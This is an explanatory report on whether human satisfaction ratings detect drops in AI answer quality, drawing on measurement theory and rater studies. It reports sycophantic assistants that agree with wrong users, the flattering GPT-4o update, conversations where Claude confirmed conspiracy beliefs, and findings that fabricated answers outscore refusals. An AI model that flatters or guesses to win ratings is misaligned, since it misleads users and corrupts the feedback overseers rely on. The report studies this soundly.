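# Can human satisfaction ratings detect a drop in the quality of AI outputs?

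## What would it mean for a rating to detect a drop in quality?

A satisfaction rating is a person's report of how pleased they are with an AI system or one of its answers. Companies that build chat assistants collect these ratings from ordinary users and from people they pay. They use the ratings to train models and to help decide whether a new version is better or worse than the last. Both uses assume that ratings fall when answers get worse.

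Suppose a developer replaces one version of an assistant with another. Of the users who rated an answer, 80% gave it a thumbs-up in the month before the change, and 80% did in the month after. Quality may have stayed the same. But the share could also stay at 80% if the new version made more mistakes that users could not spot, if users spotted the mistakes and clicked thumbs-up anyway, or if the users who rated answers in the second month were more forgiving.

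An unchanged thumbs-up share doesn't show that quality has held steady unless someone has shown that the share would have moved if quality had fallen. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against a similar mistake, reading "no significant difference" as "no difference". In one of their examples, researchers comparing two treatments for internal bleeding enrolled 100 patients, although their own calculation called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of finding the difference they had said would matter. They found none and concluded that the treatments worked equally well.

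### The forms of rating and their uses

The simplest form of rating is an optional thumbs up or thumbs down beneath an answer. Because it is optional, it may come from only a few users. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs up or down to fewer than 2% of the reports produced by Asta, a set of AI tools for scientists. The Asta team measured success by clicks on links instead.

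A Likert-type rating is a score on a short ordered scale, usually 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to chat assistants, participants rated three statements after each task, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The statements were about the output, the conversation and how productive they had felt.

In a preference judgment, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The best-known collector of these judgments is Arena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and presses one of four buttons, for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad" (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The models' names appear only after the vote. NVIDIA documents a finer-grained version for its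 own developers, with five grades from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B" and options to mark both outputs as bad or skip the match.

Voters who press the "both are bad" button are making an absolute judgment, as they do when they give thumbs or Likert-type ratings. Chen and colleagues model the vote using the quality the voter perceives in each of the two answers and a threshold that an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. If even the better answer falls short of the threshold, the voter rejects both. Otherwise the voter picks the better one. Rejecting both therefore depends on the voter's own standard rather than on the gap between the two answers, which determines a preference. LMArena, as the site called itself for a time, described rejection the same way, telling visitors that sometimes both responses "aren't up to your standards".

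According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns votes into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. The method gives every AI model a strength score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. On the scale that Arena borrowed from chess, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Because the predictions depend only on gaps, taking 100 points off every model would leave them unchanged, so a decline common to all models would not show in the ranking. "Both are bad" votes could supply the missing information, but the early leaderboard code quoted in *Human level representation?*, a forum thread, scored them as ties, so two dreadful answers were recorded the same way as two equally excellent ones.

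Developers use ratings to train models as well as to evaluate them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users have served as one of those grades. Often a developer first trains a reward model on human ratings to score answers in place of the raters.

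To decide whether to release a model, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and compares it with the current one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o did better than the existing model in such a test, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Buyers also use ratings when they choose models from public leaderboards, and Arena's *How It Works* says the site shares some of its visitors' feedback with developers, including feedback on unreleased models.

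### Why quality needs a criterion of its own

In *Chatbot Arena*, a conference presentation of the platform, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". This view has considerable merit. A wedding toast, for example, has no correct answer to compare it with, so if the person who asked for it is delighted, there is little left to check. NVIDIA recommends human voting for such cases, where no ground truth exists, and advises developers to use another method when they have a correct answer and a way to score against it.

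If quality meant satisfaction, however, every drop in quality would be a drop in satisfaction by definition, and asking whether ratings can detect it would be empty. People also ask assistants about things they do not know. A user who asks for the maximum safe dose of a medicine can tell whether the reply is clear and courteous, but would have to consult another source to tell whether the number is right. So quality has to mean how well an answer does its job by some criterion that a person can check without looking at the ratings, such as whether a program passes its tests, whether the court case in a footnote exists, or whether a translation keeps the "not" in the original. Degradation is a fall in this kind of quality between two versions or two periods of a system.

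Satisfaction can also change while the answers stay the same. Chen and colleagues draw on expectation-confirmation theory, which explains consumer satisfaction by how people compare what they get with what they expected. Someone whose expectations have risen will find the same answer disappointing.

The separation has a drawback, because any checkable criterion covers only part of what people want. An assistant might pass as many programming tests as before but become curt or long-winded, and users who rated it lower would be responding to a real change. Whether their lower ratings count as an error depends on which criterion the developer meant, which is a reason to name the criterion before looking at the ratings.

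### Reliability, validity and sensitivity

Researchers who design questionnaires for patients face a similar task, since they also use people's reports to tell whether something has got better or worse. Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2010), in *The COSMIN study reached international consensus on taxonomy, terminology, and definitions*, put competing definitions to a panel of experts over four rounds. 43 experts took part, and the panel settled on three broad properties.

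Reliability is the degree to which a measurement is free from error. A patient who has not changed should get the same score next week, or from a different assessor. Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. Responsiveness is its ability "to detect change over time in the construct to be measured", where the construct is the subject of the questionnaire, such as pain or mobility. Sensitivity would be a plainer word for responsiveness, but the panel avoided it because doctors already use it for the share of sick people whom a diagnostic test correctly identifies.

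According to the panel, validity and responsiveness differ only in that validity concerns a single score and responsiveness concerns a change in score. The experts also removed the word "important" from the draft phrase "important change". A developer has to decide separately how big a change must be to matter.

Mokkink and colleagues point out that a questionnaire needs all three properties if it has to track people over time, but can do without responsiveness if it only has to tell them apart at one moment. The same holds for AI ratings. A leaderboard ranks a hundred models on a given day, whereas a release decision or a monthly dashboard follows one product through time. Good evidence that ratings can rank models is not evidence that they can track changes in one product. Shepard (2016) makes the general point about educational tests. The profession's official standards define validity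 by the evidence for "proposed uses of tests", so a score that is valid for one purpose can be worthless for another. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) observes that the field of AI has paid limited attention to whether an evaluation captures what it is claimed to capture.

A reliable measure can fail to register change, as Guyatt, Walter and Norman (1987) explain in *Measuring change over time*. They define reliability as the share of all variation in scores that comes from true differences among the subjects. Suppose raters always score an assistant's programming help near 4.5 and its poems near 3.5. Those scores are highly reliable because they consistently separate the two tasks. If the assistant then begins to make factual errors that the raters do not see, the scores stay the same and remain just as reliable. A measure with low reliability can also register change. When all the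 subjects are nearly alike, true differences make up little of the variation, so reliability is low, even though a real change might shift every score by a wide margin.

Guyatt and colleagues proposed an index of responsiveness that relates the smallest difference worth caring about to the variability of scores among subjects who have not changed. In the opening example, suppose a degradation worth catching would lower the thumbs-up share by two points. That drop will stand out if the share for an unchanged model varies by half a point from week to week, but not if it varies by four points. To learn how much the share varies when quality stays the same, the developer needs something that certainly has not changed, such as a frozen reference, which is an old answer or an old model kept exactly as it was and rated again in each period.

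### Four possible outcomes

Crossing what happened to quality with what happened to the ratings gives four cases.

| | Ratings fall | Ratings do not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality fell** | Hit | Miss |
| **Quality did not fall** | False alarm | Correct silence |

The developer sees only whether ratings fell and wants to know whether quality fell. How much the developer can learn from the ratings depends on how often they fall when quality has fallen and how often they fall when it has not.

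Steady ratings are evidence that quality hasn't dropped only to the extent that ratings fall more often after bad updates than after harmless ones. Suppose a developer ships 100 updates, 10 of which make the product worse, and investigates whenever the thumbs-up share drops by more than a percentage point. If the share drops that much after 8 of the 10 bad updates and 18 of the 90 harmless ones, 74 updates prompt no investigation, and 2 of those are bad. An update that prompts no investigation then has under a 3% chance of being bad, compared with 10% for all updates. If the share instead drops that much after only 2 of the bad updates and the same 18 harmless ones, 80 updates prompt no investigation, and 8 of those are bad. The chance is still 10%, so the developer learns nothing from the absence of a drop.

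Lowering the threshold for an alarm does not solve this, because a developer that investigates every drop of a tenth of a point will catch more bad updates but also investigate more false alarms. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies decisions on noisy evidence, separates the ability to tell two states apart from the readiness to sound the alarm. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulae. The usual measure of this ability is *d′*, which equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The developer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a *d′* of about 1.7. If both rates are 20%, *d′* is zero, and in the standard model changing the threshold will not raise it.

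Ratings might fall in the same week as quality for an unrelated reason, such as a page redesign that annoyed users. The table would count this coincidence as a hit. *The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. In this strict sense, ratings detect a drop in quality only if the worse answers cause the lower ratings.

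### The path from a worse answer to a lower figure

For a rating to detect a drop in quality, the rater has to notice that something is wrong and then mark the answer down, which someone who is polite, hurried or charmed by the tone may not do. The scale also needs room to record the difference. If people give five out of five to anything they can use, answers can slip from excellent to adequate and still get a five. Raters must apply the same standard before and after the change, and there must be enough of them to distinguish the difference from chance.

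Suppose a legal assistant used to invent a court case in 4 of every 100 answers, and the new version does so in 10. Users give each answer a thumbs-up unless they notice an invented case and decide to mark the answer down. If they notice and mark down every one, the thumbs-up share falls from 96% to 90%, which is easy to see. If they notice only half, it falls from 98% to 95%. If they also mark down only half of what they notice, it falls from 99% to 97.5%. A hundred ratings of each version would then contain about one thumbs-down before the change and two or three after it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

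Next, suppose users become more lenient. In the second month they still notice half of the inventions, but they punish only a fifth of those instead of half. With ten inventions per hundred answers, users notice five and punish one, so the share stays at 99% even though any lawyer would say quality has fallen. The share would also fall for an unchanged product if users became stricter, or in an unlucky month with few ratings.

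When raters see the old and new answers side by side, the same person judges both at once, so their standard does not have to stay the same from one month to the next. But they still have to notice the drop in quality. If no user looks up the court cases, the thumbs-up share in this example is 100% in both months, even if users are candid and their standard is steady. Collecting more ratings would only make the developer more certain that nothing had changed.

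## Do raters notice when an answer is worse?

To test whether raters notice a flaw, a researcher has to know about it from another source. Some researchers plant errors in an answer or a recording. Others ask specialists to mark the errors, or test the same model on questions with known answers. In these experiments, people caught some kinds of damage better than automatic tests did, but they missed many factual errors, especially when an answer sounded confident.

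### Damage that people see and tests miss

Developers often quantize a finished model, storing its numbers at lower precision so that it runs faster and needs less memory. The smaller model may write worse answers, so researchers can use quantization to study a real drop in quality. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) compared quantized models with the originals in several languages. Storing the largest model's numbers at 4 bits each instead of 16 lowered its average score on automatic tests by 0.3% in French and 1.7% in Japanese, but human evaluators reported drops of 16.6% and 16.0%.

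The evaluators spoke the language at native level. They read a prompt and two answers, one from each version of the model, in random order. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 and then said which they preferred. The human percentages are win rates calculated from these preferences, so they aren't on the same scale as the test scores. A model can lose many comparisons because of a slight flaw that appears in most of its answers. Even so, French speakers found the French version noticeably worse, although the tests showed almost no damage.

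The tests could miss the damage. One consisted of more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and a model can pick the right letter while writing awkward prose. Another checked whether the model replied in the user's language. The quantized model passed it as often as the original, so the evaluators were probably not reacting to answers in the wrong language. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) describes the damage that Marchisio and colleagues found as a loss of naturalness, which is hard to measure without native speakers. Its automatic tests of another model showed no disproportionate loss outside English, but it used no human raters, so native speakers might still have noticed a difference.

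The human evaluators' advantage may have come mainly from reading whole answers. When Marchisio and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge paired answers, its judgments also showed a severe drop, of 25.9% on challenging prompts.

Raters can spot some flaws without special skill. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked paid online crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in the output of then-current models, which had summarized news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. To check that the crowdworkers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes swapped in an answer to a different prompt. Raters scored it below the answer beside it more than 97% of the time. They also agreed closely about whether a model had refused to answer, with a score of 0.94 where 1 is perfect agreement, but less closely about factual errors, with a score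 of 0.64.

### Errors of fact and confident wording

Hosking and colleagues suspected that people are more likely to believe a statement when it sounds confident. In a second experiment, they gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers. The researchers then checked a sample more carefully themselves to estimate the true number of errors. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

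| Tone of the answer | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Conflicts with the prompt, crowdworkers | Conflicts with the prompt, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

When the models had no instruction about tone, the researchers found factual errors in about one answer in five, while the crowdworkers found them in fewer than one in twenty. The researchers found errors twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but the crowdworkers found them only a third as often. A developer who changed an assistant's tone from cautious to assertive and relied on crowdworkers would have concluded that it had become more accurate.

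The researchers' figures are rough, because they checked 300 answers across five writing styles and had a hypothesis that could have influenced their judgments. The apparent doubling could be due partly to chance and partly to the cautious answers being shorter and making fewer claims that could be wrong. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 22 percentage points between the researchers and the crowdworkers on assertive answers. Assertive wording even seemed to hide repetition, which people can spot without outside knowledge. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive answers, and the crowdworkers found it in 1.2%.

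The crowdworkers' marks also seem to reflect their general impression of an answer. They were more likely to call an answer factually wrong when it responded to the wrong prompt, even though the mismatch doesn't affect whether its statements are true. In the first experiment, a separate group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered these scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. This group may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not minded.

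Raters can also fail to notice a loss of factual knowledge when they compare answers side by side. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes did worse. As the researchers added more of ChatGPT's answers to the training data, the ratings levelled off while accuracy on factual questions declined.

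The crowdworkers had seen a real improvement, since the imitations stayed on task and the original models often failed to follow instructions. The tests used different questions from the 255 prompts, so we can't tell from them how many of the rated answers were false. One pair of answers that Gudibande and colleagues published suggests how raters could miss errors. Asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the imitation each wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitation's was wrong throughout but sounded just as authoritative.

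People without medical training have the same difficulty with medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay readers judged doctors' answers and AI answers of high and low accuracy. For completeness and satisfaction, the accurate AI answers averaged 4.03, the inaccurate ones 3.77 and the doctors' answers 3.55. The difference between accurate and inaccurate AI answers was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The readers found the inaccurate AI answers about as satisfying as the doctors' answers.

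### What the rater is asked

Whether raters notice a flaw can depend on which quality they are asked to rate. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, introduced six kinds of defect into good recordings of a customer-support voice agent. Three raters, who did not know which recordings were altered, scored each one from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The researchers counted a defect as caught if the raters' average score was at least one point lower than for the original recording. The table shows how often raters caught the defects on three of the eight qualities.

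| Planted defect | Audio clarity | Pronunciation of names and numbers | Overall fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud noise | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Clipping (cutting off the peaks of the sound wave) | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Halved sampling rate | 5 of 7 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Brief silence | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Swapped vowel | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Missing fragment of speech | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

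The raters marked down audio clarity in all eight recordings, so they clearly heard the clipping. Yet their average score for overall fidelity did not fall by a full point in any of them. A developer who had asked only for an overall score could have missed the clipping. Of the six defects, only loud noise reliably lowered the overall score.

The last three defects were short, with silences lasting less than a second and missing fragments and swapped vowels less than half a second. The researchers placed the silences and cuts at random, so some may have fallen where the agent was not speaking. Their rule was also strict, because the three raters had to take off three points in total to lower the average by one. A single rater who took off one point for a defect would not have counted.

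The experiment also provides newer evidence that people can hear problems that software misses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same recordings. It didn't mark down audio clarity for any of the clipped recordings, or pronunciation for any of the noisy ones, while the human raters did both in all eight. These were the only two differences between Gemini and the raters that held up when Sayyad and colleagues compared the judgments recording by recording. With so few recordings, most of the other differences could be due to chance.

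Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested whether people notice when an assistant is misleading them. They asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to debug two programs, each containing four planted errors. The students debugged one program with a chatbot that tended to correct their misconceptions and the other with a sycophantic chatbot, which agreed with them even when they were wrong. The researchers varied which chatbot came first and which program it was used for.

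The students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, but they gave the two similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 24 said they had noticed no difference. Another five described differences such as formatting or tone, and only seven mentioned anything related to sycophancy. Some students blamed themselves, including one who thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it poor questions.

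The students did rate the corrective chatbot higher for helping them consider alternative ideas. They also felt more engaged when using it and were more inclined to think they had improved the program. They had some basis for judging this, because they could display the program's accuracy and other measures as they worked. The similar helpfulness ratings are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Bo and colleagues chose the number of students to detect a medium-sized difference and could easily have missed a small one.

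A correct answer can lower a rating. One student told the corrective chatbot that the program did not have a particular fault, and the chatbot correctly replied that it did. The student ignored the advice and, still believing the chatbot was wrong, later gave it a low score for reliability.

### Expertise

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had untrained crowdworkers and professional translators score the same translations from 0 to 6. For English to German, seven sets of translations came from machines and three from people. The researchers compared the scores with a standard set by a second group of professionals, who marked every error and how serious it was.

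| English-to-German translations | Crowdworkers' average | Professionals' average |
|---|---|---|
| Best human set | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Best machine set | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine set | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The professionals rated the best human translations 1.2 points above the best machine translations, but the gap was only 0.2 points in the crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers could still detect some differences in quality, since they ranked two of the human sets first and ranked the same machine last as the professionals did. But their scores changed much less with quality than the professionals' did, so a developer using their scores would have found it harder to tell a real drop from chance variation.

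In Chinese-to-English translation, the crowdworkers' ranking was less reliable. They gave first place to a machine that the professionals ranked seventh. They also ranked a German translation that human translators had deliberately made less literal below two machines, although the professionals ranked it above all seven machines. Inexperienced judges can therefore miss real flaws and also mistake unusual but correct choices for flaws.

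*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a similar result from an earlier project covering 11 languages. Crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did, both for fluency and for how well they conveyed the meaning, and made very few corrections.

These findings are compatible with the quantization study, in which human evaluators noticed more damage than the automatic tests detected. Native speakers can judge well whether an answer in their language sounds natural, but to judge a translation they also have to compare it closely with the original. Freitag and colleagues found that most of the serious errors were mistranslations, and a mistranslated sentence may read well by itself. Ratings from an established translation competition, some of them by crowdworkers, agreed less with the professionals' error marking than many automatic measures did.

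### The work of checking

Most of these results make sense given how much work it takes to find a flaw. Anyone who knows the language can see a refusal, a garbled sentence, broken formatting or a reply in the wrong language. But a rater has to go back to the article to see that a summary misstates it, and has to know the right date or look it up to see that a date is wrong.

A subtle bug may appear only when someone runs the program on unusual input. Gudibande and colleagues left programming out of their human comparison because crowdworkers could not review it reliably. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

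Omissions are hard to notice because a rater has to know what a good answer would have included, or see another answer that includes it. Few students noticed that the sycophantic chatbot offered no alternative ideas, and one who did attributed this to not having asked for any. However, the direct evidence on omissions is more limited than the evidence on factual errors, and a missing fragment of speech in a recording is only roughly comparable to a missing warning in medical advice.

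Paid raters often have little time to check. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, and paid them 60 pence for each pair of answers. The median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking both answers for at least seven kinds of error. Haste could explain why they also missed conflicts between an answer and its prompt, since finding those required only a close reading of both texts.

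Raters may also pay more attention to errors when someone tells them what to look for. In one experiment, some crowdworkers checked an answer for specific errors before giving an overall score, and others gave a score without that check. The first group's scores followed the errors more closely. The experiment did not establish how much of this came from noticing more errors and how much from caring more about them.

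Access to sources helps only if people use them and the sources settle the question. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or use any other tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for every question, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers, which suggests that the wrong ones did not look suspicious enough to prompt a search.

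Visiting ordinary websites did not predict whether participants reached the right answer. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, and had given the chatbot the most common misleading answer from the search results. Searching would probably help more with checking a simple date or spotting a court case that does not exist. Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with medical questions in which web searches improved accuracy and made people less likely to accept the AI's answer blindly. In that experiment, people who had the AI's help still did worse overall than people without it.

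Participants who knew more about chatbots and AI were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, but those who felt familiar with the topic were less likely to. Raters' sense of their own expertise may therefore be a poor basis for choosing who should check an answer. A friendly tone also had an effect, as assertive wording did. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot used friendly phrases and emojis.

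These participants decided whether to accept an answer, rather than rating their satisfaction with it. They also received a small bonus for accuracy, which gave them more reason to check the answer than most people have when they click a thumbs-up.

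## Can ratings stay high, or rise, when quality falls?

Even raters who notice that an answer is wrong may prefer it to the alternatives. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults 18 questions each, along with a chatbot's response to each question. The questions covered everyday health, law, finance and science, such as whether to wash chicken before cooking it. Some responses were correct, some were fabricated, and some only said that the chatbot was unable to answer. The researchers prepared the responses in advance with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and modelled each fabricated answer on the correct one so that the two would look alike. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5 and, except for refusals, also rated how accurate it seemed.

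One group saw no refusals. The other four saw either two or four, with a reason (for example, that the chatbot had found conflicting information) or without one. The table shows the range of averages across the groups.

| Response | Satisfaction | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.75 to 3.78 | 3.86 to 3.98 |
| Fabricated answer | 2.97 to 3.09 | 3.05 to 3.16 |
| Refusal with a reason | 1.41 to 1.91 | not asked |
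| Refusal without a reason | 1.23 to 1.24 | not asked |

Satisfaction fell by 0.69 to 0.81 points when answers were false, and perceived accuracy fell by about as much. If two versions of an assistant answer every question and one makes more things up, the more truthful one should tend to score higher on ratings like these. But refusals scored 1.08 to 1.79 points below false answers, so an assistant that starts guessing instead of refusing can raise its ratings while giving more false information.

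Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 20 without giving a reason. Based on the average ratings in this experiment, its mean satisfaction score would be about 3.25. A new version that gave false answers to those 20 questions would score about 3.60. If it also gave false answers to 45 of the other 80, leaving 35 correct answers and 65 false ones, it would still score about 3.25, the same as the old version. This calculation assumes that people rate each kind of response the same way regardless of how many of each kind they see. Nahar and colleagues found that refusals did not detectably change satisfaction with the other answers, but their participants always saw as many false answers as true ones. Users of an assistant that was wrong about two-thirds of the time might lose patience with it.

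Raters can reasonably give a refusal a low score, since it leaves the question unanswered. But someone who believes a false answer about food safety may fall ill, while someone who gets no answer can still look elsewhere. If the developer's criterion counts false information as worse than none, the ratings wrongly place the false answer above the refusal.

At the end of the session, participants also rated the chatbot as a whole on qualities such as trustworthiness, competence and usefulness. These ratings did not differ detectably between the groups, even though some participants had seen four refusals and others none. A developer who collected only overall ratings would have missed a reaction that was obvious in the scores for single responses.

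The experiment may overstate how much satisfaction falls when answers are false, because participants had to think about the accuracy of every answer. Ordinary users clicking a thumbs-up do not have to, and the experiments with planted errors showed that people often overlook false statements. The gap in satisfaction between correct and false answers was also smaller among people who strongly disliked uncertainty (0.67 points) than among people who minded it less (0.84 points).

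### Agreeing with the user

An assistant can also win approval by giving in when users disagree with it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its standing instructions. The baseline version had no added instructions. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy first and to hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. They told a mildly sycophantic version to affirm the user before gently raising any concern, and a strongly sycophantic one never to say that the user was wrong.

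The researchers gave all four versions a general-knowledge test. In a separate truthfulness test, they repeatedly challenged each version's answers, arguing for a wrong or different answer, and recorded how often its final answer was correct. Then 200 people each discussed three policy proposals (stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one version. After each discussion, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they were satisfied with the conversation.

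| Version | General knowledge | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | (reference) |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 0.64 higher |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 0.47 higher |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 0.52 higher |

The differences in satisfaction are statistically adjusted. The unadjusted averages were 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the baseline, the highest of the four.

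Satisfaction was higher with the baseline than with the objective version, although the baseline's accuracy under challenge was 22 percentage points lower. The strongly sycophantic version's accuracy under challenge was only 8.7%, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, but satisfaction with the two did not differ detectably. Only about 50 people used each version, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

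Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, which limits what the comparison can show. The policy proposals had no correct answer, so participants never rated a version of the assistant for abandoning a correct answer. Their scores show that people can be happy with an assistant that is unreliable in other tasks, but not whether they would stay happy while it misled them.

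Tone could also explain much of the gap, because participants may have objected to the objective version's manner more than to its disagreement. It had instructions to skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers short and point out flaws in the user's reasoning even when nobody had asked, while the sycophantic versions had instructions to be warm. Participants gave the objective version 3.66 for treating their views with respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one.

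In a second study, 198 other people used the four versions to get feedback on two emails, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about a noisy neighbor. An AI grader scored the drafts before and after the feedback, and the emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Naveed and Fain found no detectable difference in the emails' final quality between the four versions, including the sycophantic ones. Both emails were simple, though, and people might have needed frank criticism more in a harder task.

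Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, came closer to separating agreement from tone. In their first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes posted on a Reddit forum, which had judged the poster to be in the wrong each time. Participants read an AI response that either sided with the poster or gave the forum's verdict. The researchers used GPT-4o to write both kinds of response in two styles, one like a close friend and the other more like a machine.

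Participants rated responses that took their side 9% higher in quality on average, and they trusted the AI more after reading them. These preferences held in both styles, so a friendly manner cannot fully explain them. Participants who read those responses were also 28% less willing to apologize or make amends.

In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which Cheng and colleagues had instructed to treat the user's behavior as either justified or unjustified. As before, people who talked to the agreeable version rated its responses higher in quality, by 9%, than people who talked to the other version. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

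The first experiment gives firmer evidence that ratings can favor a worse answer, because it had an outside standard, the forum's verdict, though that was only popular opinion. The second experiment had no outside standard. Its disagreeable version was told to find fault with the user whatever the facts, so it must have criticized some people unfairly. The 9% difference in that experiment is between a chatbot that always excuses the user and one that always blames them. A chatbot that weighed each case might have scored higher than both.

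These were paid participants in experiments. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied thumbs ratings from ordinary users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They ran an automatic classifier on more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 to flag those in which Claude might have distorted the user's picture of reality, made moral judgments on the user's behalf, or taken over personal decisions. In some flagged conversations, Claude had confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. In others, it had written romantic messages for users to send word for word.

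For all three kinds of problem, flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations in general. The pattern was similar across topics, so the higher share was not simply due to people rating conversations about relationships more generously than those about programming.

Sharma and colleagues point out that users rated whole conversations, so a user might have liked a different part from the one the classifier flagged. They also could not tell how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The classifier flagged a risk of harm, which is weaker than evidence of a bad answer. The ratings are therefore consistent with users preferring worse answers but do not prove it.

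A smaller set of conversations contained signs that harm had already happened. The share of thumbs-up ratings was again above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values or taken on a judgment that was not really theirs. Many users in the latter group expressed regret, such as people who had sent a message drafted by Claude and then felt that it did not sound like them. This suggests that ratings can reflect harm once the user knows about it. Most thumbs ratings probably come too early for that, because users usually rate advice before finding out how it turns out.

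### Speed, length and a friendly manner

Ratings can also change when the wording of an answer doesn't. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Chatbots normally display an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. From March 2026, the site sometimes saved money by reusing an answer that the same model had already given to the same prompt. It chose at random whether to show a visitor a reused answer or a new one. Reused answers usually appeared in full in less than a second.

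The researchers found 265 answers that had received votes both when they appeared gradually and when they appeared at once. Leaving out ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, a difference of roughly 200 points on Arena's ranking scale. Voters were also more likely to call the text superficial or incorrect when it appeared at once, and less likely to call it complete. The result was similar in a wider comparison that relied on the random draw, where reusing an answer lowered its chance of winning by about 26 percentage points.

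This influence can produce both kinds of error. Ratings could fall after a developer began reusing stored answers, even if the text was as good as before. If the developer later went back to displaying answers gradually, the resulting rise in ratings could hide a real decline in the text's quality.

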